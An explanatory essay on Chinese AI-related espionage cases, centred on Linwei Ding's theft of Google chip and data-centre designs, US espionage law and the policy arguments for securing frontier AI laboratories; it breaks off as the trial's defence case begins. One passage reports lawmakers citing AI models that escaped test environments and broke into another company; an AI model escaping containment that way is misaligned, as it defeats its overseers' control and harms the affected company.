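# Chinese espionage cases and the argument for security at frontier AI laboratories

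## What can be stolen from an AI laboratory, and what US law calls espionage

Frontier AI laboratories are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train the most capable AI models. Since 2024, advocates of tighter security at these companies have cited US prosecutions of engineers for taking technology to China. The best-known defendant is Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer. In January 2026, a jury convicted him of seven counts each of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. In August, the trial judge threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence but kept the theft counts, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

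People tend to conclude from a case like this that someone took secrets, that a Chinese company stood to gain, that the Chinese state was involved, and that the thief obtained an AI model. Each of these claims needs its own evidence, and a case may support some but not others, depending on what the thief took, how, and for whom.

### Four things worth taking

A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that make up the model. For a frontier model, they fill terabytes of storage. Anyone who has them can run the model without the developer's monitoring or rules of use. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, concentrates on weights because they combine everything that goes into training: data, computing power and research. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra,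 which a thief would not have to pay.

The thief also needs the model's architecture and the computing power to run it. The architecture is the plan of how the numbers fit together, and a skilled engineer might infer it from the weights themselves. RAND put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words, at 2024 prices. The hardware is a larger hurdle than that figure suggests. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip of the period, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a one-terabyte model would need at least 13 of them. Many companies could afford that, though serving millions of customers would take many more chips. Training takes far more computing power than running the model. RAND cited an estimate of thousands of GPU-years for GPT-4. A GPU-year is one such chip running for a year.

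Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods for training better models more cheaply. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a follow-up RAND study, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) included in this category methods for the main training run, for improving a model afterwards, and for running it efficiently. Some are very small. Experts at the study's workshop said that an overheard phone call or a chat at a party could leak an idea as important as the attention mechanism, which its inventors published and which modern language models rely on. Other methods take tens of thousands of lines of code to implement.

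The value of such methods is clearest in the computing power they save. Across language models from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a company that acquired a year of a rival's progress could in principle match an earlier result with about a third of the computing power. A stolen method can also improve every model the thief trains from then on, whereas stolen weights provide one model, ready to use. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to improve it. Someone who had stolen this technique before publication would not have obtained a model, but could have made each later model much more usable.

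A stolen training method is of little use to a thief without the chips, data and engineers to apply it, though the thief could sell it to a better-equipped buyer. Methods also lose value, some within weeks, as other researchers discover the same ones or better ones.

Source code is a third target, and it often contains algorithmic secrets in working form. A thief who has the code for a training system does not have to rebuild the system, and can also search the code for security flaws. The thief may have to adapt the code considerably, since engineers write such systems for particular chips and networks.

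The fourth target is chip and data centre designs, which were the subject of the Ding case. *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, 2025) lists designs for Google's own AI chips, its systems built on graphics processors and a custom network card, along with the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. Reuters reported that some of the chip designs were meant to give Google an edge over Amazon and Microsoft in cloud computing and to reduce its dependence on Nvidia. A competitor could use material like this to build a large training cluster sooner and with fewer mistakes. It would still need a manufacturer able to produce the chips, and it would have to train its own model because the designs do not include Google's.

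### Four ways to take them

An insider is someone with legitimate access to a company's systems, such as an employee or contractor. Ding uploaded more than 1,000 files from Google's network to his personal cloud account over about a year, according to prosecutors. Insiders can take documents and code this way without much trouble, but weights are harder to move. RAND pointed out that the size of the weights makes unauthorised copying easier to notice, and that most people who work with a model don't need to read the raw file. A company can therefore make staff use the weights through software that prevents copying.

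A rival can also recruit the people who know the secrets. Hiring from a competitor is usually lawful, and engineers take their skills with them when they change jobs. The legal trouble starts when a recruit also brings protected information. Buchalter's *Civil Jury Instructions Under the DTSA* (2025), a law firm's model instructions for civil trials, states that a trade secret can include information a person has memorised. It is often hard to separate an engineer's general expertise from an employer's secrets. RAND's list of threats also includes covert recruitment through bribery, extortion, or placing a candidate in a job at the target company.

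Attackers can break into a company's network by exploiting software that the company has not updated, tricking employees into giving up passwords, or entering through a supplier. An attacker who controls an employee's account can look much like an insider to the company's security team, so some defences work against both intruders and insiders.

Distillation can reproduce some of a model's abilities without access to its weights or the laboratory's internal systems. A customer sends the model large numbers of questions, collects the answers, and trains another model on them. A buyer whom the laboratory would turn away can open an account under a false identity or go through a middleman. Distillation is hard to treat as trade secret theft because the laboratory sells the answers, though the buyer may well be breaking the terms of the account.

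How much protection a laboratory needs depends on who is likely to try these routes. RAND proposed a five-step scale for the security of model weights:

- **SL1** can likely stop amateurs.
- **SL2** can likely stop most professional hackers looking for easy targets.
- **SL3** can likely stop criminal syndicates and insiders.
- **SL4** can likely stop most standard operations by the leading state-backed groups.
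- **SL5** could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

The scale first includes dishonest employees at SL3, so a laboratory that meets only SL2 has not designed its defences with them in mind. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues later drew up a parallel scale for algorithmic secrets, which are harder to secure because they exist in conversations and in people's heads.

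### The two federal offences

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 created two federal crimes, economic espionage (section 1831 of Title 18 of the US Code) and theft of trade secrets (section 1832). Both involve trade secrets. A trade secret is information that is valuable because others do not know it and that its owner has tried to keep secret. The requirement to try to keep it secret gives laboratories a legal reason to take security seriously, since the law may not treat a company's methods as trade secrets if the company leaves them unprotected. Weights that a developer has published for anyone to download cannot be trade secrets.

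Both crimes cover knowingly stealing, copying, sending or receiving the secret without permission, but they differ in what prosecutors must prove about the person's purpose. The table follows the statutory text in the U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* and the neighbouring section, and two model jury instructions from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California: *Economic Espionage (18 U.S.C. § 1831)* and *Theft of Trade Secrets (18 U.S.C. § 1832)*. The $250,000 figure for the fine comes from Reuters.

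| | Economic espionage (section 1831) | Theft of trade secrets (section 1832) |
|---|---|---|
| Beneficiary | A foreign government, or a body or agent of one | Anyone other than the owner |
| State of mind about the benefit | Intent or knowledge | Intent |
| Kind of benefit | Any | Economic |
| Harm to the owner | No such element | Intent or knowledge that the owner will suffer injury |
| Link to commerce | No such element | A product or service in, or intended for, interstate or foreign commerce |
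| Maximum for a person, per count | 15 years in prison and a $5 million fine | 10 years in prison and a $250,000 fine |
| Maximum fine for an organisation | $10 million or three times the secret's value to it, whichever is greater | $5 million or three times the secret's value to it, whichever is greater |

Prosecutors can charge attempt or conspiracy under either section. They then have to prove that the defendant reasonably believed the information was a trade secret, but not that it was one.

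The same act of copying can be theft of trade secrets, economic espionage or both, depending on what the person intends and knows. Suppose an engineer at an American laboratory copies a file describing an unpublished training method to her own laptop, then resigns, planning to use it at a Shenzhen start-up with private owners and customers. If she wants the start-up to profit and knows her old employer will lose by it, she has committed theft of trade secrets. If she also knows that a provincial government owns most of the start-up, prosecutors could charge her with both crimes, because the company may then count as a "foreign instrumentality", the statute's term for an entity that a foreign government substantially owns, controls, sponsors, commands, manages or dominates. If she instead gave the file to a Chinese ministry out of loyalty, with no thought of anyone making money, economic espionage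 would fit and theft of trade secrets might not.

Walter Liew and his company were convicted under both sections over DuPont's process for making titanium dioxide, a white pigment. In *United States v. Liew* (2017), an appeals panel upheld part of the outcome and reversed part of it.

### A Chinese company or the Chinese state

A jury can therefore find that a secret was stolen for a Chinese company without finding that it was stolen for the Chinese state. Legal sources are not entirely consistent on how closely the state must be involved in the theft. The Ninth Circuit advises judges to use its economic espionage instruction where there is evidence of intelligence activity that a foreign government sponsored or coordinated. Ding made a similar argument when he asked Judge Vince Chhabria to dismiss the charges in 2025. *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (Courthouse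 News, 2025) reports that Chhabria refused, ruling that the text of section 1831 contains no such requirement. The defendant also need not have handed the secret over, and the benefit to the government can be reputational, strategic or tactical.

Under this reading, prosecutors need not prove that anyone in the Chinese government directed the theft, but they must show that the defendant intended or knew that it would benefit that government. Chhabria distinguished this from a benefit to China as a country or to the defendant's own finances. If an engineer steals trade secrets hoping that his start-up will prosper and that Chinese industry will catch up with America's, those hopes alone do not make the theft economic espionage.

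One argument holds that Chinese policy blurs this line. It rests first on talent programmes, through which Chinese authorities recruit scientists and engineers with experience abroad. US prosecutors alleged in the Ding indictment that state-sponsored programmes encourage people doing research outside China to send their knowledge back in exchange for salaries, research funds or laboratory space. Applicants may well promise in writing to serve national goals. Such an application is evidence of a link between a private venture and the state, but it is weaker evidence of motive, because founders everywhere tell governments what they want to hear when money is on offer. Chhabria had a similar suspicion in 2025, when he wrote that Ding might have been "benefiting himself through an opportunity PRC was providing".

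The other support is China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, which obliges organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work. On this view, it hardly matters whether a stolen secret goes first to a private firm, because the authorities can demand it later. A laboratory has good reason to consider that risk when deciding how to guard its weights, but the law is much less useful to a prosecutor. A duty that applies to every company in China cannot show what one engineer intended or knew when he copied a file. If that duty alone made every Chinese company an arm of the state, the separate offence of economic espionage would cover almost any theft for a Chinese employer.

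## How the cases are used to argue for laboratory security

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of online essays on the future of AI. In one chapter, *Lock Down the Labs*, which advocates of stronger security still quote, he accused American AI laboratories of treating security as an afterthought.

Aschenbrenner cited the Ding case in one sentence of the chapter as an example of Chinese industrial espionage, calling it "probably just the tip of the iceberg". In a footnote, he used it to show how weak security was. According to the indictment, Ding pasted Google's material into the Notes application on his work laptop, saved the notes as PDFs and uploaded them. Aschenbrenner thought Google probably had the best security of any AI developer, so the same method should work elsewhere. He believed Ding was caught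 because he was careless, for example in openly promoting start-ups in China.

Most of Aschenbrenner's argument rests on points other than the espionage cases. He listed what intelligence agencies have already done, such as breaking into an iPhone using only its phone number. He also expected AI to become a more valuable target. He thought companies might build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do intellectual work at least as well as people, by about 2027, and that every intelligence agency would then make AI its top priority.

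For the moment, he worried more about algorithmic secrets than about weights. He estimated that better methods brought about a threefold gain each year, so stealing two years' worth of secrets would help as much as having ten times as many chips. He guessed that US export controls raised Chinese laboratories' computing costs about threefold, so a single year of leaked methods could cancel out the controls' effect. A thief who took GPT-4's weights without the methods behind them would gain much less. He most feared the theft of a future model able to do AI research, which China could use to catch up even from far behind.

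Aschenbrenner predicted that American laboratories would leak key AGI breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026, and it is hard to say whether he was right. A competitor can use a stolen training method without any public sign of the theft, and Chinese researchers may discover the same method themselves.

### The argument in five steps

Later writers make much the same argument, though they choose different cases and ask for different things. Its steps are:

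1. Thieves have already taken valuable secrets from American AI companies. Court records and companies' own disclosures can show this directly. Ding's theft convictions, which survived the August ruling, establish it for chip and data centre technology.
2. The Chinese state wants more of these secrets. The best evidence of a government's intentions comes from intelligence reporting, hacking that investigators have traced to state groups, and prosecutions of Chinese officials. A case against an engineer helps only if it also shows a link to the state.
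3. The weights of frontier models are the greatest prize. This calls for technical and economic analysis of what a thief could do with them. The Ding case is of little help, because the secrets in it were designs and software for building and running data centres.
4. Present security would not stop a state. The evidence here consists of expert reviews, tests in which hired attackers try to break in, and past breaches. A company that fails to notice one employee copying files would probably also miss a trained agent doing the same.
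5. Governments should therefore require better security. That depends on what the measures cost and on whether companies would adopt them anyway.

A company loses money when someone steals its secrets, so it already has a reason to protect them, and poor security does not by itself justify legal requirements. Advocates reply that the company bears only part of the loss. Aschenbrenner described a conflict between each laboratory's commercial interest and the national interest, using the example of security measures that slow research by 10%.

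Security measures that slow research by 10% delay it by about five weeks a year. If the only goal is to preserve the American lead, they are worthwhile when they prevent China from stealing more than five weeks' worth of progress a year. A company that adopts them, however, also falls five weeks behind any American competitor that does not. Aschenbrenner compared research at 90% speed with a lead of zero, because he assumed China would otherwise steal everything, but his argument would hold with much less theft.

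### Which cases support which demands

Some advocates cite thefts that did not involve the asset they most want to protect. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, a 2025 opinion article, is about models that companies use internally before release or never release at all. As evidence that developers struggle with security, it cites a 2023 breach of OpenAI's internal messaging system and the 2024 charges against Ding. The OpenAI intruder obtained details of how the company designed its systems. Neither incident involved the theft of an unreleased model, so the article has to infer from stolen documents that weights could be stolen too. It also argues that if an unreleased model were stolen, Chinese developers could use distillation to transfer its abilities to smaller models, which need fewer chips, and so get around US export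 controls.

Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, drew a tougher conclusion from the Google case in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (2025). He counted the indictment as a success for federal authorities but called such actions "fundamentally reactive". He is right that a prosecution cannot bring back a copied file, which is a good reason to invest in prevention but does not show how much a laboratory needs. Arnold argued for military-grade measures on the grounds that advanced AI could give Beijing military and economic superiority, and he compared laboratories to private nuclear facilities.

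The same prosecution led Jack Burnham to call for more prosecutions. Burnham is an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute. In *Justice Department Marks First Successful Prosecution of Chinese AI-Related Economic Espionage* (2026), he acknowledged that Google's security had not prevented the theft but pointed out that the company's tracking gave investigators the evidence to bring charges. He proposed no new rules for laboratories.

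Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump, collected more cases than any of these writers in *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* (2026). Besides Ding, he cited Yanjun Xu, a Chinese intelligence officer who recruited people inside American and French aviation companies between about 2013 and 2018. A US jury convicted Xu in 2021. His case shows the Chinese state directing theft, which the Ding case does not, but it comes from another industry. Mahmood also cited distillation by Chinese developers and attempts by SweetSpecter, a Chinese group, to hack OpenAI. He supported protection for whistleblowers by citing OpenAI's dismissal of Aschenbrenner, which press reports linked to Aschenbrenner's warnings about security.

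Mahmood concluded from all this that the Chinese state and Chinese companies were running a coordinated campaign. Yet he also asked the Director of National Intelligence to find out how far the state supports the thefts and how much China has gained from them. The request is sensible, but his paper treats the answers to both questions as known.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, matched her examples to kinds of secrets more carefully. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026), she cited the OpenAI breach for algorithmic secrets, the Ding case for hardware, and an April 2026 breach at Mercor, which supplies data to AI companies, for training data. She called models the companies' "crown jewels" but gave no example of anyone stealing one.

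Others argue for laboratory security without citing Ding. Toner's colleague Andrew Lohn did not mention Ding when he testified to a congressional commission on China. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, Lohn (2026) based his call for binding security rules on older Chinese hacking campaigns, chip smuggling and distillation.

| Text | Cases and incidents cited | Main demands |
|---|---|---|
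| Situational Awareness, June 2024 | Ding's arrest | At once, the practices of secretive trading firms. Later, with government help, data centres isolated from outside networks, secure rooms for researchers, security clearances and test attacks by the National Security Agency (NSA) |
| The Cipher Brief, 2025 | The OpenAI breach; the charges against Ding | Voluntary guidelines, warnings from US intelligence, and critical infrastructure status for the AI industry |
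| Arnold, August 2025 | The indictment of Ding | Rules that tighten with a model's risk. For the riskiest, audited data centres, security clearances and classification as state secrets |
| FDD, February 2026 | Ding's conviction | More espionage investigations, stronger enforcement of export controls and closer scrutiny by grant-making agencies |
| Mahmood, April 2026 | Ding, Xu, SweetSpecter, distillation, Aschenbrenner's dismissal | Minimum security standards for all American AI developers, whistleblower protection, NSA test attacks and an intelligence estimate |
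| Toner, April 2026 | Ding, the OpenAI and Mercor breaches, distillation | More cooperation with government, clearer law on vetting staff and sharing warnings, and whistleblower protection |
| Lohn, April 2026 | Older hacking campaigns, chip smuggling, distillation | Mandatory cybersecurity standards for large developers, and proof of security as a condition of public support |

Members of Congress often cite distillation and chip smuggling to argue for laboratory security, where Aschenbrenner and Arnold cite the Ding case. Arnold endorsed the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, which would direct the NSA to write a security guide for AI developers. When its sponsor, Representative Darin LaHood, explained the bill in Fox News' *House bipartisan bill directs NSA to create 'AI security playbook'*, he pointed to distillation by the Chinese developer DeepSeek and to chips smuggled through Singapore.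 The findings in the House Select Committee on China's *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must* (2026) concern purchases of chips and chipmaking equipment, smuggling, and the use of fraud to extract abilities from American models.

Think tanks have made similar arguments. In June 2026, the Center for a New American Security based its argument on distillation, citing a White House memorandum on "industrial-scale campaigns" based mainly in China (CNAS, 2026). *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) addressed the question after the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and after the US Treasury Secretary threatened to sanction laboratories that had built their models on theft.

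These examples show that Chinese companies want American AI, but the threats call for different defences. An isolated data centre with vetted staff would protect weights from an intruder but would not stop distillation through a customer account. But Toner warned Congress against concentrating on distillation and taking resources away from more important threats.

### Keeping a lead and keeping models out of dangerous hands

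Advocates want tighter security for two main reasons, one of which is national advantage. LaHood told Fox News that the winner of the AI race would gain great economic influence, and that AI would be critical to future warfare. Mahmood similarly wrote about helping America win.

The other reason is the danger of the models themselves. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's monitoring and modify it so that it no longer refuses requests such as those for help with a weapon. Aschenbrenner gave the example of a terrorist group or rogue state doing this. On this view, theft by criminals in any country matters, whether or not China gains from it.

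Some advocates combine the two by arguing that a lead gives developers time for safety work. Aschenbrenner thought a lead of one or two years would let American developers pause, perhaps for six months, to make a very powerful system safe. He expected both countries to race ahead without precautions if the lead were only a month or two. Representative George Whitesides made a shorter version of this argument in support of a bill on distillation and cyber defence. He said in MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards* that each month without theft by China was "a month we gain to build the safeguards this technology needs".

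Better security would preserve the time that a lead over China allows for safety work, but it would not give American companies a reason to use the time that way. They also compete with each other, and a company that is a year ahead of China but only a month ahead of its nearest American rival may feel it cannot slow down.

The two goals also lead to different priorities. Chip designs and training methods matter a great deal if the aim is to stay ahead of China, and Ding's files are a good example of what a laboratory should protect. If the aim is to keep safeguards in place, protecting the weights of the most capable models comes first. A chip design has no safeguards to remove, though it could help a competitor build larger models sooner, which would increase the pressure to race.

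A further conflict is that a company protecting its lead may prefer to disclose as little as possible, while outsiders need information to judge whether its models are safe. Toner argued that this conflict is smaller than it looks. In her view, the public and the government mostly need the results of safety tests, the goals that developers train models to pursue, and reports from whistleblowers, which overlap very little with the trade secrets a competitor would want.

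### How the wording changed with the court case

Aschenbrenner stated as fact that Ding had stolen code to take back to China, although Ding had not yet been tried. At the time, Ding faced four counts of trade secret theft and no espionage charge (Axios, *Ex-Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets*, 2024). A jury later found him guilty of the theft. The Cipher Brief and Arnold were more careful in 2025, writing of charges and an alleged plot.

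Some advocates went further after the January 2026 verdict. The Justice Department's announcement, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, described a theft "for the benefit of" the People's Republic of China. A few days later Burnham wrote that Ding had stolen the technology "on behalf of the Chinese government". Burnham's phrase suggests that the government asked Ding to act, whereas a person can try to benefit a government without its knowledge.

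In an April paper, Mahmood wrote that the jury had convicted Ding of "collaborating with Chinese intelligence officers". The day it came out, he testified to the House China committee and described an "illicit campaign" by China to acquire American AI. Even while the espionage counts stood, the verdict could not establish that Ding had worked with Chinese intelligence officers, because prosecutors had not needed to prove that the Chinese state was involved in the theft.

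Toner described the case more carefully when she testified six days later. She called Ding the first person convicted on AI-related charges under the Economic Espionage Act, and added that much of what he took concerned chips. Her description is still accurate because the surviving theft convictions fall under the same Act.

The August ruling removed the basis for the stronger versions of the argument. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reported that Chhabria found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended, between May 2022 and April 2023, that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* (Atkins, 2026) quoted the ruling's description of the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", which fits poorly with a coordinated state campaign. Burnham had written in February that prosecutors often struggle to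 prove intent to benefit Beijing, and had hoped that this case might be a turning point, but the espionage counts failed on that question.

Burnham's and Mahmood's papers both predate the ruling, so they do not show whether either man would now describe the case differently. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, the State Department has sanctioned Ding's business network over the theft while he appeals his conviction.

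A more recent appeal to Congress relies on different events. In September 2026, ten members of the House asked its leaders to pass laws on AI oversight, security and transparency. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* reported that they cited models that had escaped their test environments, including OpenAI models that broke into the AI company Hugging Face. This is an argument for security that contains models as well as protecting them from theft. Aschenbrenner made the same argument in 2024, when he called security the first line of defence against AI systems that their developers cannot control.

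### Writers who think the argument goes too far

One objection concerns timing. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, disputed the assumptions behind Aschenbrenner's forecast of AGI by 2027. If AGI is further away, there is less need to start immediately on isolated data centres, which would take years and a great deal of money to build. Simpler measures, such as checking what employees copy, depend less on the date because companies already have secrets worth stealing. Toner took a middle position in 2026, reporting that the heads of leading companies expected AGI within two to five years and arguing that its effects would be enormous even if they were too optimistic.

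A second disagreement is over how much of Chinese developers' progress comes from theft. Mahmood noted that the best Chinese models have stayed a few months behind the best American ones, and took this as a sign that Chinese companies copy each new American model. But able researchers who read published work and learn from each American release would also be likely to stay a steady distance behind. Toner told senators that nobody outside the companies could say how much distillation had helped, and that it was unlikely to be the main factor. She described Chinese scientists as "genuinely innovative" and warned against policies that assume otherwise.

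Lohn questioned whether the Chinese state wants American AI as badly as advocates suppose, and described its incentives as "mixed". Chinese companies mostly compete by offering cheap models that anyone can download, and the government blocks American AI services. It had also bought none of the American chips that Washington had recently agreed to sell, according to US testimony in April 2026. Aschenbrenner also thought that Beijing had not yet made its greatest efforts. But Lohn saw the incentives growing. Anthropic had not publicly released Mythos, a model with unusual hacking skills, so China might have to steal it to learn what it could do. AI companies also held lists of thousands of unfixed software flaws, which would be valuable to any intelligence agency.

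Other critics object to how governments use accusations of theft. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban Chinese AI Models* argues against banning Chinese models on the basis of "unproven allegations" of distillation. It treats theft as a matter for intellectual property law and calls it an abuse to use national security powers to protect a company's property. In China, Xiao wrote in *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness* that American beliefs about theft were shaping policy "whether fully substantiated or not". Tsinghua CISS, a university research centre in Beijing, published a warning that security narratives could become "tools of exclusion". These objections apply mainly to bans and trade restrictions, because a laboratory that improves its own security does not exclude anyone from the market.

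Unlike other security measures, vetting staff can exclude people. Mahmood cited an estimate that about 38% of top AI researchers at American companies took their first degrees in China. He inferred that most of them were probably Chinese citizens, bound by the National Intelligence Law, and concluded that unvetted foreign staff posed a "tremendous insider threat". But the law does not show which of these researchers would steal, just as it does not show what a defendant intended.

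Toner also wanted companies to vet and monitor people with access to sensitive secrets, but she asked for "a scalpel" aimed at individuals rather than measures against immigrants. Another article in Just Security argued that American success depends less on denying China a particular model than on whether the world's best engineers still want to build companies in the United States. Lohn said American policies had already driven some foreign researchers away and helped China's recruiters. Researchers who leave can carry unpublished methods in their heads, so broad restrictions could send China some of the knowledge they are meant to protect.

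## The case of Linwei Ding, the Google engineer

Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen, moved to California in 2010 for a master's degree and worked for two chip design companies before Google hired him as a software engineer in 2019. The Wire China's *The Moonlighter* (2026), by a reporter who attended his trial, is the fullest published account of what he did at Google.

Ding worked on the data centres where Google trains and runs its AI models. His work covered Nvidia's graphics processors and Google's own AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), which Google uses to train its Gemini models and rents to other developers, including Anthropic. He also worked on clustering, which means connecting thousands of chips so that they can share a single training job. His job gave him legitimate access to internal documents on how Google designs and sets up these machines.

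Ding took notes from his first day, some about work and at least one about a self-help book. He copied text and screenshots from Moma, Google's internal website, into the Notes application on his work laptop. On 21 May 2022 he turned 129 notes into PDF files and uploaded them to his personal Google account. He did the same in June and July, bringing the total to nearly 600 documents. Prosecutors told the jury that he uploaded a second batch of trade secrets in 2023, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the stolen trade secrets from that account to his own computer.

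Prosecutors sorted the trade secrets into seven categories, all concerning the chips, network cards and software of Google's AI data centres. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California did not mention model weights in its summary of the charges, nor did the Justice Department in its account of the verdict.

### How much he took

Reports of the case give very different figures, mostly because they count different things.

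| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| More than 500 files | Confidential files he uploaded, in the early reports of the case |
| More than 1,000 unique files | The uploads as the February 2025 indictment described them |
| 1,255 documents, about 14,000 pages | All the uploads, as prosecutors counted them at trial |
| 105 documents | The uploads that prosecutors said contained trade secrets |
| 2,425 pages, often given as "more than 2,000" | The pages that prosecutors said contained trade secrets |

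By these figures, about one document in twelve contained an alleged trade secret, and those documents made up about a sixth of the pages. Mint still used the older figure of 500 when it reported Ding's sentence in September 2026. Bloomberg Government's report on the opening of the trial mentions 14,000 files, while other reports mention 14,000 pages.

The 105 documents are the best measure of the theft because they were central to the case. The verdict form asked jurors to mark which documents they believed were trade secrets that Ding had stolen, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026). Ding uploaded 55 of them between May and July 2022, which leaves 50 for the later uploads. Accounts also differ on when the uploads ended. Prosecutors first alleged that they continued until 2 May 2023, but the trial concerned the period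 up to April.

### Rongshu, Zhisuan and the Shanghai talent plan

Ding began talking to a recruiter in China in August 2020. Over the next year and a half the recruiter put him in touch with six companies, with little result. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, thought he had too little experience with graphics processors. Another company worried that Google's systems were so self-contained that its engineers might struggle elsewhere.

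In spring 2022 the recruiter introduced Ding to Yuan Ye, chairman of Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi Technology, a start-up then working on data security. They spoke in May, the month of Ding's first upload. In June Yuan offered him the job of chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) a month, and Ding accepted while keeping his job at Google.

The Wire China reports that Yuan asked Ding about Moma that August and suggested that he tell Rongshu's software team about it. Ding replied that the documents were confidential but that a person's knowledge was not, once they had left the job. This was a reasonable understanding of the law, but he had already uploaded nearly 600 documents by then.

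After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Yuan and Ding turned to AI. Ding was in China from late October to late March, meeting with investors. By February the two had a plan to buy many Nvidia chips and build a supercomputer for training language models. They called the project Zhisuan, or "smart computing", and tried to raise $5 million to $8 million. IDG Capital, Sequoia Capital China and Sinovation Ventures declined to invest. Sinovation wanted more detail on how the system would work.

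Ding left Rongshu in late April 2023. A month later he applied to MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up programme that grew out of the local branch of Y Combinator, the Silicon Valley incubator. Prosecutors said he sent MiraclePlus a video of himself explaining technology that Google had built. He listed as a reference a Google vice president he had never met, with an email address that prosecutors said Ding had created. When someone at MiraclePlus asked for a phone call, Ding downloaded a voice-changing program to his work laptop. It is unclear whether the call took place, but MiraclePlus admitted him.

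Ding incorporated Shanghai Zhisuan Technology in October 2023, with two full-time employees and one part-time employee. Some accounts date the company to early 2023, probably because the project began at Rongshu.

Ding's dealings with state bodies date mainly from that autumn. In early November he told Lu Qi, the founder of MiraclePlus, that Lingang Group, a state-owned company in Shanghai, would invest 10 million yuan in Zhisuan if Lu took part. The next day he met officials from a government-backed technology zone in Chongqing. Zhisuan also signed an agreement with a university in Sichuan to apply jointly for national and provincial research projects. At MiraclePlus's Demo Day in Beijing in late November, Ding listed a government think tank and Sugon, a state-owned supercomputer maker, among his prospective customers. According to his slides, Zhisuan would "replicate and upgrade" Google's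 platform and adapt it to Chinese conditions.

Around early December he applied to a talent programme run by Shanghai's Xuhui district. In his application he promised computing infrastructure "on par with the international level".

These contacts are the best evidence of a link to the Chinese state. Ding was looking for money and customers in a country where many investors and customers are public bodies. The Wire China's account gives no sign that any of the bodies he dealt with knew he had copied Google's documents. Some of the links may have been weaker than he claimed, since he had already invented a reference and was trying to impress investors.

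### How Google found out

Google came close to discovering the theft in early December 2023, when its security team noticed that Ding had uploaded 66 files to his personal account. Some contained information about employees, so the team suspected that he meant to leave and recruit colleagues. Bradley Fuller, a senior investigator, questioned him by video on 8 December. Ding, who was in China, said he had no other job. He signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential Google documents from his own devices, and Fuller closed the case. According to the Justice Department, Ding downloaded the stolen trade secrets to his own computer within three weeks of signing the statement.

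To hide his absence, Ding had given his employee badge to an intern and asked her to swipe it at the office from time to time. His laptop's internet address showed that he was in China, but nobody at Google noticed the mismatch.

Ding returned to California and resigned on 26 December. A few days later someone outside Google, whom nobody has publicly identified, told the company about his Demo Day presentation. Google suspended his network access within about an hour, and investigators then found uploads of hundreds of files, many with names that matched the codenames of Google's AI chips. The next morning Ding entered the campus on a guest badge, tried repeatedly to log in, and deleted thousands of PDF files from his laptop before Google locked it.

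Google referred the case to the FBI on 5 January 2024. Agents broke down Ding's door the next morning, a day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket. In an interview that day, he said he had taken the notes only for his career. The jury never heard this because agents had not read him his rights, and Judge Chhabria ruled the interview inadmissible.

### From four counts to fourteen

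Agents arrested Ding in March 2024 on four counts of trade secret theft (Tucker, 2024, *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms*). In February 2025, a grand jury replaced these with fourteen counts, one of theft and one of economic espionage for each of the seven categories of trade secrets.

At a hearing in April 2025 on Ding's request to dismiss the espionage counts, Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*, a log of the proceedings. He nevertheless let the charges stand, ruling that they did not require the Chinese government to have taken part in the theft.

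Courthouse News reported that in his ruling, Chhabria considered the prosecutors' Zhisuan memo about marketing to public universities and city governments enough, at that stage, to allege that Ding meant to serve government bodies directly. He was more doubtful about two other prosecution theories, which rested on Ding's knowledge of China's AI policies and his wish to advance them. The prosecution therefore depended on Ding's dealings with particular public bodies, and most of those dealings came after the copying.

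### The defence case and the verdict

The trial opened on 12 January 2026. Ding's lawyers made two main arguments.

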